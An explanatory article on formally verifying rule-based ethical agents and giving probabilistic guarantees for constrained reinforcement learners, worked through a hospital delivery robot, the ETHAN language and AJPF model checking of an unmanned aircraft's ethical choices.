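# Formal verification of rule-based ethical agents and statistical guarantees for constrained learners

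## Two kinds of promise about how an agent will behave

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Engineers developed these methods for circuits and for software where a fault could kill someone. In the past fifteen years or so, researchers have also applied them to agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Some of the requirements they check are ethical, such as not endangering a person to save time, or not breaking a traffic rule unless every alternative is worse. A separate line of research starts with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and aims to keep the harm the program causes below a numerical limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses both a guarantee that a system meets its specification and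 a guarantee about the probability that it does.

Anyone who has to approve such an agent, especially a regulator, will want to know what its makers have shown about it and what the result depends on. Regulators rarely ask this much about people. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, point out that when regulators certify aircraft, they usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and do not examine the pilot's intentions further. Regulators can ask more about a program because its choices can be inspected.

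What counts as an answer varies. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, imagine a nuclear inspector who wants to be sure that a rover in a waste store will never choose to drive too close to a storage drum. That inspector wants to hear "never". Article 9 of the EU's AI Act deals in numbers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page tells developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and it allows some risk to remain provided the remainder is acceptable. (The Act phases in until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and a robot may not answer to Article 9 directly. As the law firm Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) explains, recent reforms leave AI in machinery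 mainly to the EU's Machinery Regulation.)

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a hospital robot that delivers medicines can either cross a ward, which takes 4 minutes, or go round by a long corridor, which takes 7. Its engineers assume that the corridor is harmless. On 20% of trips, patients are up and about in the ward, and a robot that enters then bumps one of them 10% of the time. A robot that picks the ward without knowing whether patients are up and about therefore has a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 chance of bumping one.

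The hospital could write its requirement in at least two ways. One is "never risk a bump when a harmless route exists", which rules out the ward whenever the corridor is open, however urgent the delivery. The other is "cause at most 0.01 bumps per trip on average", which doesn't rule out any route. This limit is half the average the robot would cause by always crossing the ward.

Over 10,000 trips, the strict wording adds 500 hours of travel compared with always crossing the ward, and nobody gets bumped as long as the corridor really is harmless and open. The looser wording saves some of those hours but allows up to 100 bumped patients. Reasonable people could prefer either, depending on how bad a bump is and what the medicines are for.

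### An agent that follows written rules

The obvious way to build the strict requirement into a robot is to write it into the program. Researchers in this area mostly use BDI agents, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues define beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing.

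A programmer also gives the agent a set of plans, and each plan has three parts. The trigger is the event that brings the plan up for consideration, typically a new goal or a new belief. The guard states what must be true of the agent, usually of its beliefs, before the plan can apply. The body is the list of steps to carry out. Two plans would do for the delivery robot:

```
new goal: deliver  :  believes corridor_open          <-  take corridor
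new goal: deliver  :  does not believe corridor_open  <-  take ward
```

In each cycle, the agent reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose trigger and guard both fit, and carries out the next step. The agent makes only the larger choices, for reasons that anyone can read in its program, while ordinary control software handles tasks such as steering around a trolley. Some languages add further features, such as ETHAN, in which the agent compares plans using an ethical policy, an explicit ranking of violations by severity.

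Two lines are easy to check by eye, but real agents have far more, and their plans interact. Model checking automatically searches all possible runs of a system, or of a model of it, for one that breaks a stated property. If the search finds such a run, it returns it as a counterexample, so the programmer can see what went wrong. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds in every run. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, distinguish checking a model of the system from checking the program itself. Checking the program is safer where possible, because it avoids the risk that the model doesn't match the code. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend BDI agents to the nuclear industry partly because a tool called AJPF can check the code that the agent will run.

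For the delivery robot, the property would be "if the agent believes that the corridor is open, it does not cross the ward". The checker tries the cases with and without that belief. If the programmer had forgotten the guard on the ward plan, and the agent picks at random when several plans fit, the search would find the run in which the agent believes the corridor is open and crosses the ward anyway. A few test drives would probably have caught this mistake too, but ten yes-or-no beliefs give 1,024 combinations, and a bug may appear in only one of them. Fisher and colleagues argue that the search stays feasible because an agent of this sort seldom reasons about exact sensor readings and instead reacts to whether the robot has crossed a threshold.

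### An agent that optimises under a limit

The looser requirement mentions an average, and an average needs probabilities. The standard way to supply them is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states that a task can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the agent got there. The delivery robot's MDP is tiny:

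| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Take the corridor | Delivered after 7 minutes, no bump |
| Start | Take the ward | Ward occupied with probability 0.2, empty with probability 0.8 |
| In the occupied ward | Drive on | Delivered after 4 minutes in all; a bump with probability 0.1 |
| In the empty ward | Drive on | Delivered after 4 minutes in all, no bump |

A decision policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. It can be random, so that the robot crosses the ward with probability 0.3, for example. Without a safety requirement, the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. If the reward is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, the robot will always cross the ward.

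A constrained MDP adds a cost and a limit on it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form. Write J_r(π) for the total reward that a decision policy π earns on average over a run, and J_c(π) for the total cost it incurs on average. The task is then

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

For the robot, each bump has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01. Under the best policy within that limit, the robot crosses the ward on half of its trips. This fraction comes from the calculation, not from a rule that a programmer wrote.

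A constrained learner is a planner or a reinforcement learner that solves a problem of this kind. A planner starts with the probabilities in the table, but a reinforcement learner has to learn them by making trips. This is a problem in a hospital, because the learner may bump patients while finding out how often it does so. Vignola and colleagues note that many algorithms meet the limit only once training has converged and may exceed it before then. Their own method requires the limit to hold in every training episode.

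### The forms a promise can take

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways of writing a safety constraint for a learner. They differ in detail, such as whether the limit applies to each moment or to a whole run, but for someone reading a guarantee the main thing is whether it speaks of certainty, probability or an average. Confidence comes on top when the guarantee rests on random data. That gives four forms:

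- **In every run:** no possible run breaks the requirement, so the robot never takes the ward while it believes that the corridor is open.
- **With at least a given probability:** a run keeps to the requirement with at least a stated chance, so that a day's deliveries pass without a bump with probability 0.95 or more.
- **On average:** the expected amount of harm stays under a limit, such as 0.01 bumps per trip.
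- **At a stated confidence level:** any of these, with the admission that the method behind it, working from random data, produces a correct statement only a stated share of the time.

On a single delivery, the average number of bumps equals the probability of a bump, because the robot bumps at most one patient per trip. Over many deliveries, the two can differ. Suppose one robot bumps a patient once in every hundred trips, while another completes ninety-nine blocks of a hundred trips without a bump and then bumps a patient on every trip of the next block. Both average one bump per hundred trips, but the chance of completing a block without a bump is 0 for the first robot and 0.99 for the second. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a suitably chosen cost, a limit on the average implies a limit on the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe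 state. The converse does not hold, so a decision policy can satisfy the limit on probability and still violate the limit on the average.

People easily confuse confidence with probability because both are given as percentages. The safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues holds with high probability, but that probability covers the randomness of learning and of the models their method samples. If it is 95%, then 95 times in 100 the procedure yields a learner whose average cost stays under the limit in every episode. It does not mean that 95% of trips pass without harm. Even when the theorem's conclusion is true, single runs can go over the limit, because the limit applies to the average.

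### How strong the promise is, and where its model came from

A regulator cannot judge from any of these forms alone whether to believe the 20% and the 10%, and a strong form of guarantee can hide weak grounds for believing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) splits a guarantee into a specification of what is acceptable, a world model that describes how the agent affects its surroundings, and a verifier that connects the two. The verifier may produce a proof for all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The paper grades world models on a separate scale, from a simulator that nobody can see inside, through models that human experts have audited, to models that provably respect the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

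They also use a simple calculation to show how the two questions are connected. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for all runs of the model over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is about 0.90 when ε is 0.001 and n is 100. A hospital should therefore treat the proof as a nine-in-ten assurance, even though it covers every run of the model.

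Rule-based agents often come with strong promises and handwritten models, while learners come with weak promises and models fitted to data. But a learner can carry an every-run promise if engineers put a shield around it, a layer that permits only actions after which the agent can still meet the safety requirement. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a classical shield as one that blocks any action with a nonzero probability of leading to a bad state. With this shield, the delivery robot would take the corridor every time, as it would under both written plans while the corridor is open. The shield's guarantee holds within the assumed model, which must include the harmless corridor. The shield also leaves the looser budget entirely unused. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example of this loss, in which the best policy under an average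 limit picks two actions with equal probability and a classical shield would forbid one of them.

Guarantees for hand-programmed agents can also be probabilistic, and the probabilities can be inaccurate. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik describe a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions before choosing one, so that it can keep a person out of danger. Researchers first checked its decisions on a simplified five-by-five grid. They then added a probabilistic model of how the person moves, none of it learned, and used PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, to compute the chance of a successful rescue. The results differed greatly from those of experiments with the robot, largely because the environment in the model differed from the one in the laboratory.

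Researchers can still analyze a model learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites recent work on learning simplified models with measurable error, which a verifier can use. Learners also depend on human assumptions. The method of Vignola and colleagues requires a bound on how far the real dynamics can stray from a prior model, and at least one decision policy that stays under the limit across everything the prior model allows. They say nobody can certify any decision policy as safe without assumptions of this sort.

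The delivery robot's promise never to take the ward while it believes the corridor is open depends on neither percentage, because the checker tries every belief the robot could hold. To conclude that no patient is bumped, the hospital must also assume that the robot's belief is correct and that the corridor is harmless. The promise of at most 0.01 bumps per trip depends on both percentages and also assumes a harmless corridor. If someone counted the patients in the ward during a quiet month, the 0.01 figure is wrong, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

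## Writing an ethical requirement so that it can be checked

A nurse would understand "never risk a bump when a harmless route exists" at once, but an engineer who wants to prove that the robot obeys it has to make the rule more precise. The engineer must decide whether a route counts as existing if the robot hasn't detected it, and whether a robot that is halfway across the ward may carry on when the corridor reopens.

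Engineers usually write an ethical requirement for a rule-based agent as a ranked list of concerns, or as a logical formula about what the agent believes and does. For a constrained learner, they write it as a constraint on the decision policy.

### A ranked list of concerns

In ETHAN, Dennis and colleagues write an ethical policy as a set of entries E(c, φ, i). Here c is a context, such as lining up for take-off, φ is an outcome to avoid in that context, and i is its rank. The higher the rank, the worse it is to let the outcome happen.

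One approach for an unmanned aircraft starts from general concerns, ranked from worst to least bad as harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. It restates these concerns for each context, because moving ten metres to the left can endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but nobody when it is in the air. A planner labels each possible plan with the concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the least bad plan.

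The hospital's strict requirement needs only two entries:

```
E(delivering, risk bumping a patient, 2)
E(delivering, arrive late, 1)
```

The ward plan is labelled "risk bumping a patient" and the corridor plan is labelled "arrive late", so the robot takes the corridor. If the corridor is closed, the ward plan is the only one left, and the robot takes it. Nobody had to write this exception, because it follows from the ranking.

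*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) relies on the same effect. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is, and telling the truth would endanger a life. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50, so the program chooses the lie but still records it as a violation. If two actions violate equally many rules at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide, and a person can then step in.

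A ranking can't represent amounts. Dennis and colleagues consider whether a plan violates a concern, but not how badly. In Drechsler and Plump's scheme, priority 100 ranks above priority 50 but is not twice as important. A ward with one patient on their feet and a ward with thirty would get the same label. The looser requirement of at most 0.01 bumps per trip therefore can't be written as a ranked list.

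A ranking leaves the reader to work out what the agent must do in each case, but it can be turned into explicit statements that a theorem prover can handle. Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a car that should stay below 30 km/h on ice, for safety, and above 80 km/h on a highway, out of respect for other drivers. On an icy highway it cannot do both. If safety ranks first, the car must obey the ice rule whenever there is ice and the highway rule on any highway without ice. When two rules apply and some action satisfies both, the agent must choose such an action.

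### A formula about beliefs and actions

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" (written □) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. For BDI agents, researchers add an operator B, for "the agent believes". The strict requirement becomes

□ (B corridor_open → ¬ enter_ward)

This is the property from the earlier model-checking example, with → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not". If the engineer had written "is in the ward" instead of "enter", a robot halfway across the ward would break the rule as soon as it learned that the corridor had reopened, whatever it did next.

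The formula also replaces "a harmless route exists" with "the agent believes the corridor is open". This is usual in the field. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, show that their agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". But a robot that never looks at the corridor never believes that it is open, so it can cross the ward on every trip and satisfy the formula perfectly. The hospital needs a second formula:

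□ (enter_ward → B corridor_checked)

A robot that sits in its charging dock all day satisfies both requirements, so the hospital also has to require some progress. One suitable kind of property, from Luckcuck and colleagues, is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal.

### A constraint on the decision policy

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) separates the task from the ethics. The task is an ordinary MDP, and the ethics is a test ρ that a decision policy π either passes or fails. The agent looks for the best decision policy that passes. The paper offers several versions of the test, two of which suit the hospital.

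One uses a set F of forbidden states. A decision policy passes if it never picks an action that could lead to one:

T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every f in F,

where T(s, a, f) is the probability of landing in f after taking action a in state s. The other version is the average-cost limit of a constrained MDP: each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total may not exceed a tolerance τ.

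The looser requirement already has the second form. The strict requirement allows the robot to use the ward when the corridor is closed, so the engineer should forbid only bumps on trips that began with the corridor open. The state therefore has to record whether the corridor was open when the robot set off. Forbidding the state "has bumped a patient" on every trip works while the corridor is open, but when it is closed, the only way to deliver is through the ward, and no decision policy passes. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider.

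Read literally, the forbidden-state test also covers states the robot never visits. No action in the occupied ward is sure to avoid a bump, so even a robot that always takes the corridor fails the test. The version that Svegliato and colleagues give to the solver avoids this problem because it multiplies each probability by how often the robot takes that action in that state.

They also measure how much an ethical requirement reduces task performance, and call this loss the price of morality. The delivery robot takes 3 minutes longer per trip under the strict requirement, and 1.5 minutes longer under the looser one, than if it always crossed the ward. In their simulations of a self-driving car on three journeys, forbidding hazardous driving reduced the value of the decision policy by 15% to 20% compared with the unconstrained policy. Forbidding inconsiderate driving as well raised the loss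 to between 21% and 28%.

### Why not just change the reward?

An engineer could drop the constraint and instead subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for each bump. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to c minutes of travel. Crossing the ward then counts as 4 + 0.02c minutes on average and the corridor counts as 7, so the two are equal when c is 150. Below 150, the robot always crosses the ward and causes twice the permitted number of bumps. Above 150, it always takes the corridor and leaves the allowance unused. No penalty makes it reliably cross on half its trips, which is what the looser requirement is meant to achieve.

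Svegliato and colleagues tested this choice with seven experts in planning and robotics who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. They gave the experts a working model of a self-driving car heading for an office. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per journey on average. It could never drive fast in heavy traffic. Each expert enforced these rules twice, in random order, once by rewriting the reward and once by declaring duties, penalties and a tolerance.

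With the declared constraint, every expert produced the fastest possible decision policy that met the requirements. Most of the decision policies from the rewritten rewards either drove faster but broke the rules too often or were needlessly slow, much as the delivery robot switches between the ward and the corridor. Using the constraint also took less time, 24 minutes on average compared with 45.

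I expect the direction of this result to hold up, since the delivery robot arithmetic supports it. But seven people is a very small sample, and the researchers were testing their own method. The main rule, at most one violation in expectation, is also exactly the kind of requirement their tolerance expresses. The "never" rule fits less well, because a finite penalty under a tolerance only makes fast driving in heavy traffic rare, while a forbidden state would exclude it.

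The experts also did not choose the requirements themselves, so the study shows how well people can encode a given rule but not whether they would choose a good one.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification is the right one. A model checker does verification, so it can correctly show that a system meets its specification even when the specification is wrong.

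Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, ask what one should prove about an ethical agent, given that people disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas. They disagree with the common view that an agent is correct by construction, and so needs no proof, once its values are written out explicitly and the people affected have approved them. Their evidence is a smart home they helped to build.

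The home had to decide what to do about a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of the principle's conditions is that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. The developers assigned a value of +10 to people being safe and −1 to the lights being on, since lights use electricity. They expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate everybody.

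The agent refused to turn on the lights. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so having them on was a bad consequence that served as the means to a good one. The principle ruled this out, even though the total was +9. Every number looked sensible, and the agent had followed the principle faithfully. The developers could not agree on a fix, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer part of the chain that leads to safety.

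They distinguish two kinds of property. The first is that the agent applies its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always picks the least bad option by the theory's own standard. The smart home would have passed this check. The second is that the theory and its numbers give the right answer in particular situations, for example that the home always evacuates when there is a fire, by day or by night. The smart home fails this check, and a model checker can find the failure. Verification tools can therefore help with validation, provided that someone supplies the situation and the right answer from outside the specification.

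### A ranking printed in reverse

The original ETHAN paper contains what looks like a small error of the kind that verification cannot catch. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. In the text, Dennis and colleagues rank hitting the manned aircraft as worst, at 4, but the printed program for the same scenario reverses the ranks.

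| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, people | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

If the agent uses the ranks in the text, it turns left and damages itself and some lights. If it uses the ranks in the program, its best plan is to drive into the manned aircraft, and turning left is the worst of the three plans.

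This is probably a slip in the listing. Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turns left, and the ranks in their listing for another scenario match the text. The aircraft also turns left in the slides of a later talk, *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023). The published proofs don't depend on the slip, because they concern a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on.

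But suppose an engineer had loaded the printed ranks and then tried to prove that the agent obeys its ethical policy. The property to prove would be that whenever the agent risks violating a concern, every other plan risks violating one ranked at least as high. The agent drives straight on, which risks violating a concern of rank 1. Both alternatives risk damage to its own aircraft, which has rank 4, so the property holds and the proof succeeds.

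If an engineer wrote the property from the text, it would require that the agent never risk hitting the manned aircraft when another plan avoids this. The checker would then return the straight-on run as a counterexample. The proof is an independent check on the agent only to the extent that the property comes from an independent source.

### Finding the mistake before the proof

Some faults in a requirement can be found without outside judgement because the rules contradict each other. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for such faults. Users write rules in near-English, in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless...". In a trial, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped them identify 40 problems. For example, one rule for a care robot required it to call the emergency services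 when the smoke alarm sounded, and another blocked the call if a person on the floor had not agreed to it.

The hospital could easily produce such a clash. "When a delivery is urgent, arrive within 5 minutes" conflicts with "take the corridor when it is open" because the corridor takes 7 minutes, which neither rule states. Some conflicts appear only partway through a task. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the same tool found that a patient-monitoring system gets stuck when a patient's consent changes during outdoor tracking, because the new consent forbids the tracking and the monitoring goal forbids stopping it. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, look for related faults, including rules that can never apply because nothing else in the system establishes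 their conditions.

A consistent set of rules can still be a bad one. Kolyakov and colleagues describe a tool that partly checks for this. A user writes down a harm, and the tool searches for a situation in which the system obeys every rule and the harm still happens. The tool can only check for harms that somebody has thought of.

People can misjudge what a formal specification allows, so having them read it is a limited safeguard. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people the rules for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. On average, people were right 45% of the time. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants were especially bad at spotting rules that allowed a loss. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to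 be overconfident.

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that translating an agent's formal properties into plain language would help people compare them with the real requirements. Siu and colleagues compared an English version with the raw formulas and a decision tree, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Their English kept the structure of the formulas, so a freer translation might do better, but this would need testing.

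Language models can now draft the specifications too, and Drechsler and Plump propose using them to translate policy documents into formal properties for experts to approve. Results from ordinary software suggest that this approval will matter a great deal. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) finds that the checking tool accepts specifications from stronger models more often, but that this does not directly make them faithful to the requirement. In *AuXSpec* (2026), people reviewed 300 programming problems with formal specifications. Of the 14 specification errors found, 9 were caught only by this review, after a theorem had already been proved against the wrong statement.

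I think the most useful review for the hospital would start with cases and leave the formulas until later. A nurse may struggle to judge □ (B corridor_open → ¬ enter_ward), but can say whether the robot should cross a busy ward when the corridor is open and a patient needs adrenaline now. If the nurse says it should, the strict requirement is wrong, and a robot proven to obey it would deliver the adrenaline three minutes late.

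## Model checking the choices of a rule-based agent

Once the hospital has settled on a requirement, someone must still show that the robot's program meets it. ETHAN, the language whose ranked concerns the hospital's two entries follow, is a good case to trace from start to finish because it is small and Dennis and colleagues published the plans, the ranks and the exact properties they proved.

### How ETHAN picks a plan

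ETHAN extends a BDI language called Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues assume that the everyday plans, which the programmer wrote in advance, are already ethical. For their unmanned aircraft, this means the plans have been verified against the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN as a system for exceptional circumstances, when an agent may have to fall back on techniques that are hard to verify, such as planning or learning.

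ETHAN adds the ranked concerns to Gwendolen and has the agent pick the least bad of the plans that a planner has labelled with them. It also changes the reasoning cycle in two ways:

- The agent remembers which plans it has tried for the current goal and doesn't pick them again.
- It turns to the external planner only when it has no untried plan left, and then sends it the goal and the relevant concerns.

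The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered giving the planner the whole ethical policy and letting it return the best plan, but they preferred to keep the policy private. Their prototype had no real planner. They wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand, so all their proofs about ETHAN assume the labels are correct.

To compare two plans, count the concerns that each one risks violating at every rank. Then go down from the worst rank to the first one where the counts differ. The plan with the smaller count there is the more ethical. If the counts never differ, the plans are equally ethical. (The printed definition contains a slip, which makes its first condition compare one plan's concerns with each other, but the paper's examples make the intention clear.)

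In one of those examples, the aircraft is low on fuel, can't find a safe landing site and gets three suggestions from the planner:

| Landing site | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

The agent rejects the field with people because landing there risks a violation of rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but landing near the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground, a violation of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. Violations of lower rank can't outweigh one of higher rank, so a plan that risks one violation of rank 5 would lose to a plan that risks ten of rank 4.

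### An intruder that copies every turn

For their proofs, Dennis and colleagues chose a scenario in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and doesn't get out of the way. Four concerns apply: breaking the rule to turn right (rank 2), breaking the 500-foot rule on low flying (rank 2), hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), and hitting another aircraft (rank 4).

When the sensor detects the intruder, the agent switches from its cruising phase to emergency avoidance and adopts the goal of avoiding a collision. Its one everyday plan for this goal is to get a route to the right, fly it and wait a moment. If the sensor then no longer detects the intruder, the agent drops its belief in the intruder and has achieved its goal.

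Suppose the intruder is still there. The agent has already tried turning right and has no other plan, so it asks the planner, which returns three:

| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule | 2 |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule, objects on the ground, other aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |
| Return to base | Other aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left, because the other two plans both risk a violation of rank 4. The intruder matches this turn as well. The remaining plans, an emergency landing and a return to base, are equally bad at rank 4, but the landing is worse at rank 3. The agent therefore returns to base, and this time it escapes. If the intruder had followed again, the agent would have had only the landing left.

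### Running the agent's own program down every branch

The intruder could also give way at the first turn, or vanish and reappear while the aircraft is turning left. To cover every such run, Dennis and colleagues used the tool AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe in *Model checking agent programming languages*.

The ETHAN interpreter is a Java program. AJPF runs it, with the agent's program loaded, on a special Java virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine takes one path through a program, but this one can save the program's state at a point on the path, follow one option to its end, then return and follow the next.

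Some of the options AJPF explores come from the environment, another Java program that the engineer writes to feed perceptions to the agent. Wherever that program makes a random choice, such as whether the intruder is still on the sensor, AJPF tries every outcome. When several agents share an environment, a scheduler keeps a list of the active ones, and the checker also branches over which goes next, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains.

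How much the environment program should restrict the agent's possible perceptions is a matter of judgement. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) recommend restricting them very little. They list every perception that the agent's program can react to and have the model checker try all combinations. A property verified this way holds whatever information reaches the agent, without a model of how the world produces that information. However, the search is larger, and the result covers the agent's decisions but not their effects.

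At the end of each reasoning cycle, AJPF compares the agent's current state, including its beliefs, goals and intentions, with earlier states. If it finds a match, it abandons the branch because it has already covered everything that could follow. Otherwise, it numbers the state and records which of the basic statements in the property are true there. Engineers have to exclude irrelevant data from the comparison. If the state included a count of the cycles so far, for example, every state would look new and the search might never finish.

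### From a formula to a search for a bad run

AJPF's property language combines the temporal operators with B and four others:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | the agent has f as a goal |
| I f | the agent has f as a goal and has selected a plan for it |
| A f | f was the latest action to change the environment |
| P f | f is true in the environment, whether or not the agent has noticed |

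The belief operator is deliberately simple. It checks f against the agent's stored beliefs, using the agent language's rules of inference. It can't express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs, and it can't contain "always" or "eventually". It also distinguishes not believing f from believing that f is false. For example, a robot that has never looked at the corridor believes neither that it is open nor that it is closed.

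To check a property, AJPF looks for a run that satisfies the property's negation. For a rule of the form □ (p → q), "whenever p is true, q is true", the negation is ◇ (p ∧ ¬q), "at some point p is true and q is false". AJPF turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a run one state at a time. This automaton needs only two positions. It starts in a waiting position, where it can stay whatever it reads. When it reads a state in which p is true and q is false, it can move to a position that marks a violation, where it stays for the rest of the run.

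AJPF steps the agent and the automaton together, so it explores pairs of an agent state and an automaton position. The search ends when a run violates the property, which makes that run a counterexample, or when no unexplored pairs are left, which proves the property for that environment.

### What the four proofs establish

AJPF's property language has no operator for ethics, so Dennis and colleagues made the ETHAN agent keep extra beliefs about which plans are applicable, which ones it has tried and which concerns each plan puts at risk. When the agent selects a plan that risks violating φ, it also adds the belief concern(φ). The rule others_violate(L) is true if every untried plan risks violating at least one concern on the list L.

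Let φ1 be the turn-right rule, φ2 the 500-foot rule, φ3 hitting objects on the ground and φ4 hitting another aircraft. The four properties are:

□ (B concern(φ1) → B others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4]))

□ (B concern(φ2) → B others_violate([φ2, φ3, φ4]))

□ (B concern(φ3) → B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))

□ (B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))

Together, the four properties mean that the agent selects a plan that violates a concern only if every untried plan violates something at least as serious. The list for φ2 leaves out φ1, which has the same rank, so the property for φ2 is slightly stricter than the ranks require. The environment let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so the search covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. All four properties held, and each check explored 54 states in 21 to 25 seconds on an iMac with 4 GB of memory.

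Now suppose that a programmer had made a mistake in the comparison of plans, and the aircraft returned to base before it tried turning left. The check of the fourth property would fail, with a run like this:

```
state 0   cruising, no intruder
state 1   intruder head-on; new goal: avoid collision
state 2   turned right; intruder still there
state 3   planner has returned three plans
state 4   return to base selected
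              concern(φ4)            = true
              others_violate([φ4])   = false
```

In state 4, turning left is still untried and doesn't risk hitting an aircraft, so not every untried plan violates φ4. AJPF itself records less than this about a state, only a number and the truth value of each basic statement.

The four properties don't catch every mistake of this kind. An agent with no ethical ranking might try the planner's suggestions in the order the paper lists them (left turn, emergency landing, return to base). It would make the landing too early, since returning to base risks only one of the landing's three violations. But all four properties would still hold. When the agent selects the landing, the only untried plan is the return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft, and φ4 is on all four lists.

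The properties therefore test how ETHAN compares the worst violations of two plans, but not how it breaks a tie. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of a similar kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. For this scenario, one more would do:

□ (A emergency_landing → B already_tried(return_to_base))

A reviewer could find the gap in the same way, by asking which bad agents would pass the check. This question is useful for any proof of this kind, and a reviewer can ask it without knowing how the model checker works.

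Dennis and colleagues call their verification preliminary. They were unhappy with the extra beliefs, because beliefs added only for the proof could in principle change the agent's behaviour. A richer property language would avoid the problem, but they left that for later work. They also left open how well the method scales.

### An agent whose values change with the context

In ETHAN, the ranks depend on the phase of flight, but someone has to supply a ranking for each phase. JUNO, a 2021 system, builds such changes into its reasoning cycle. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, define a context as a condition paired with a set of changes to the agent's values. Their example is a smart home that can switch on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. By default, it gives a value of 50 to the residents' safety and 10 to their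 being able to see. At night, the value of being able to see drops to 0.

In each cycle, the agent reads its sensors, resets to the default values and applies the changes for every context whose condition is true. Contexts that can be true at the same time are not allowed to set the same value differently, so the order in which the agent applies them doesn't matter. The agent then passes the result to an ethical reasoner, which returns the permissible actions, and carries out one of them.

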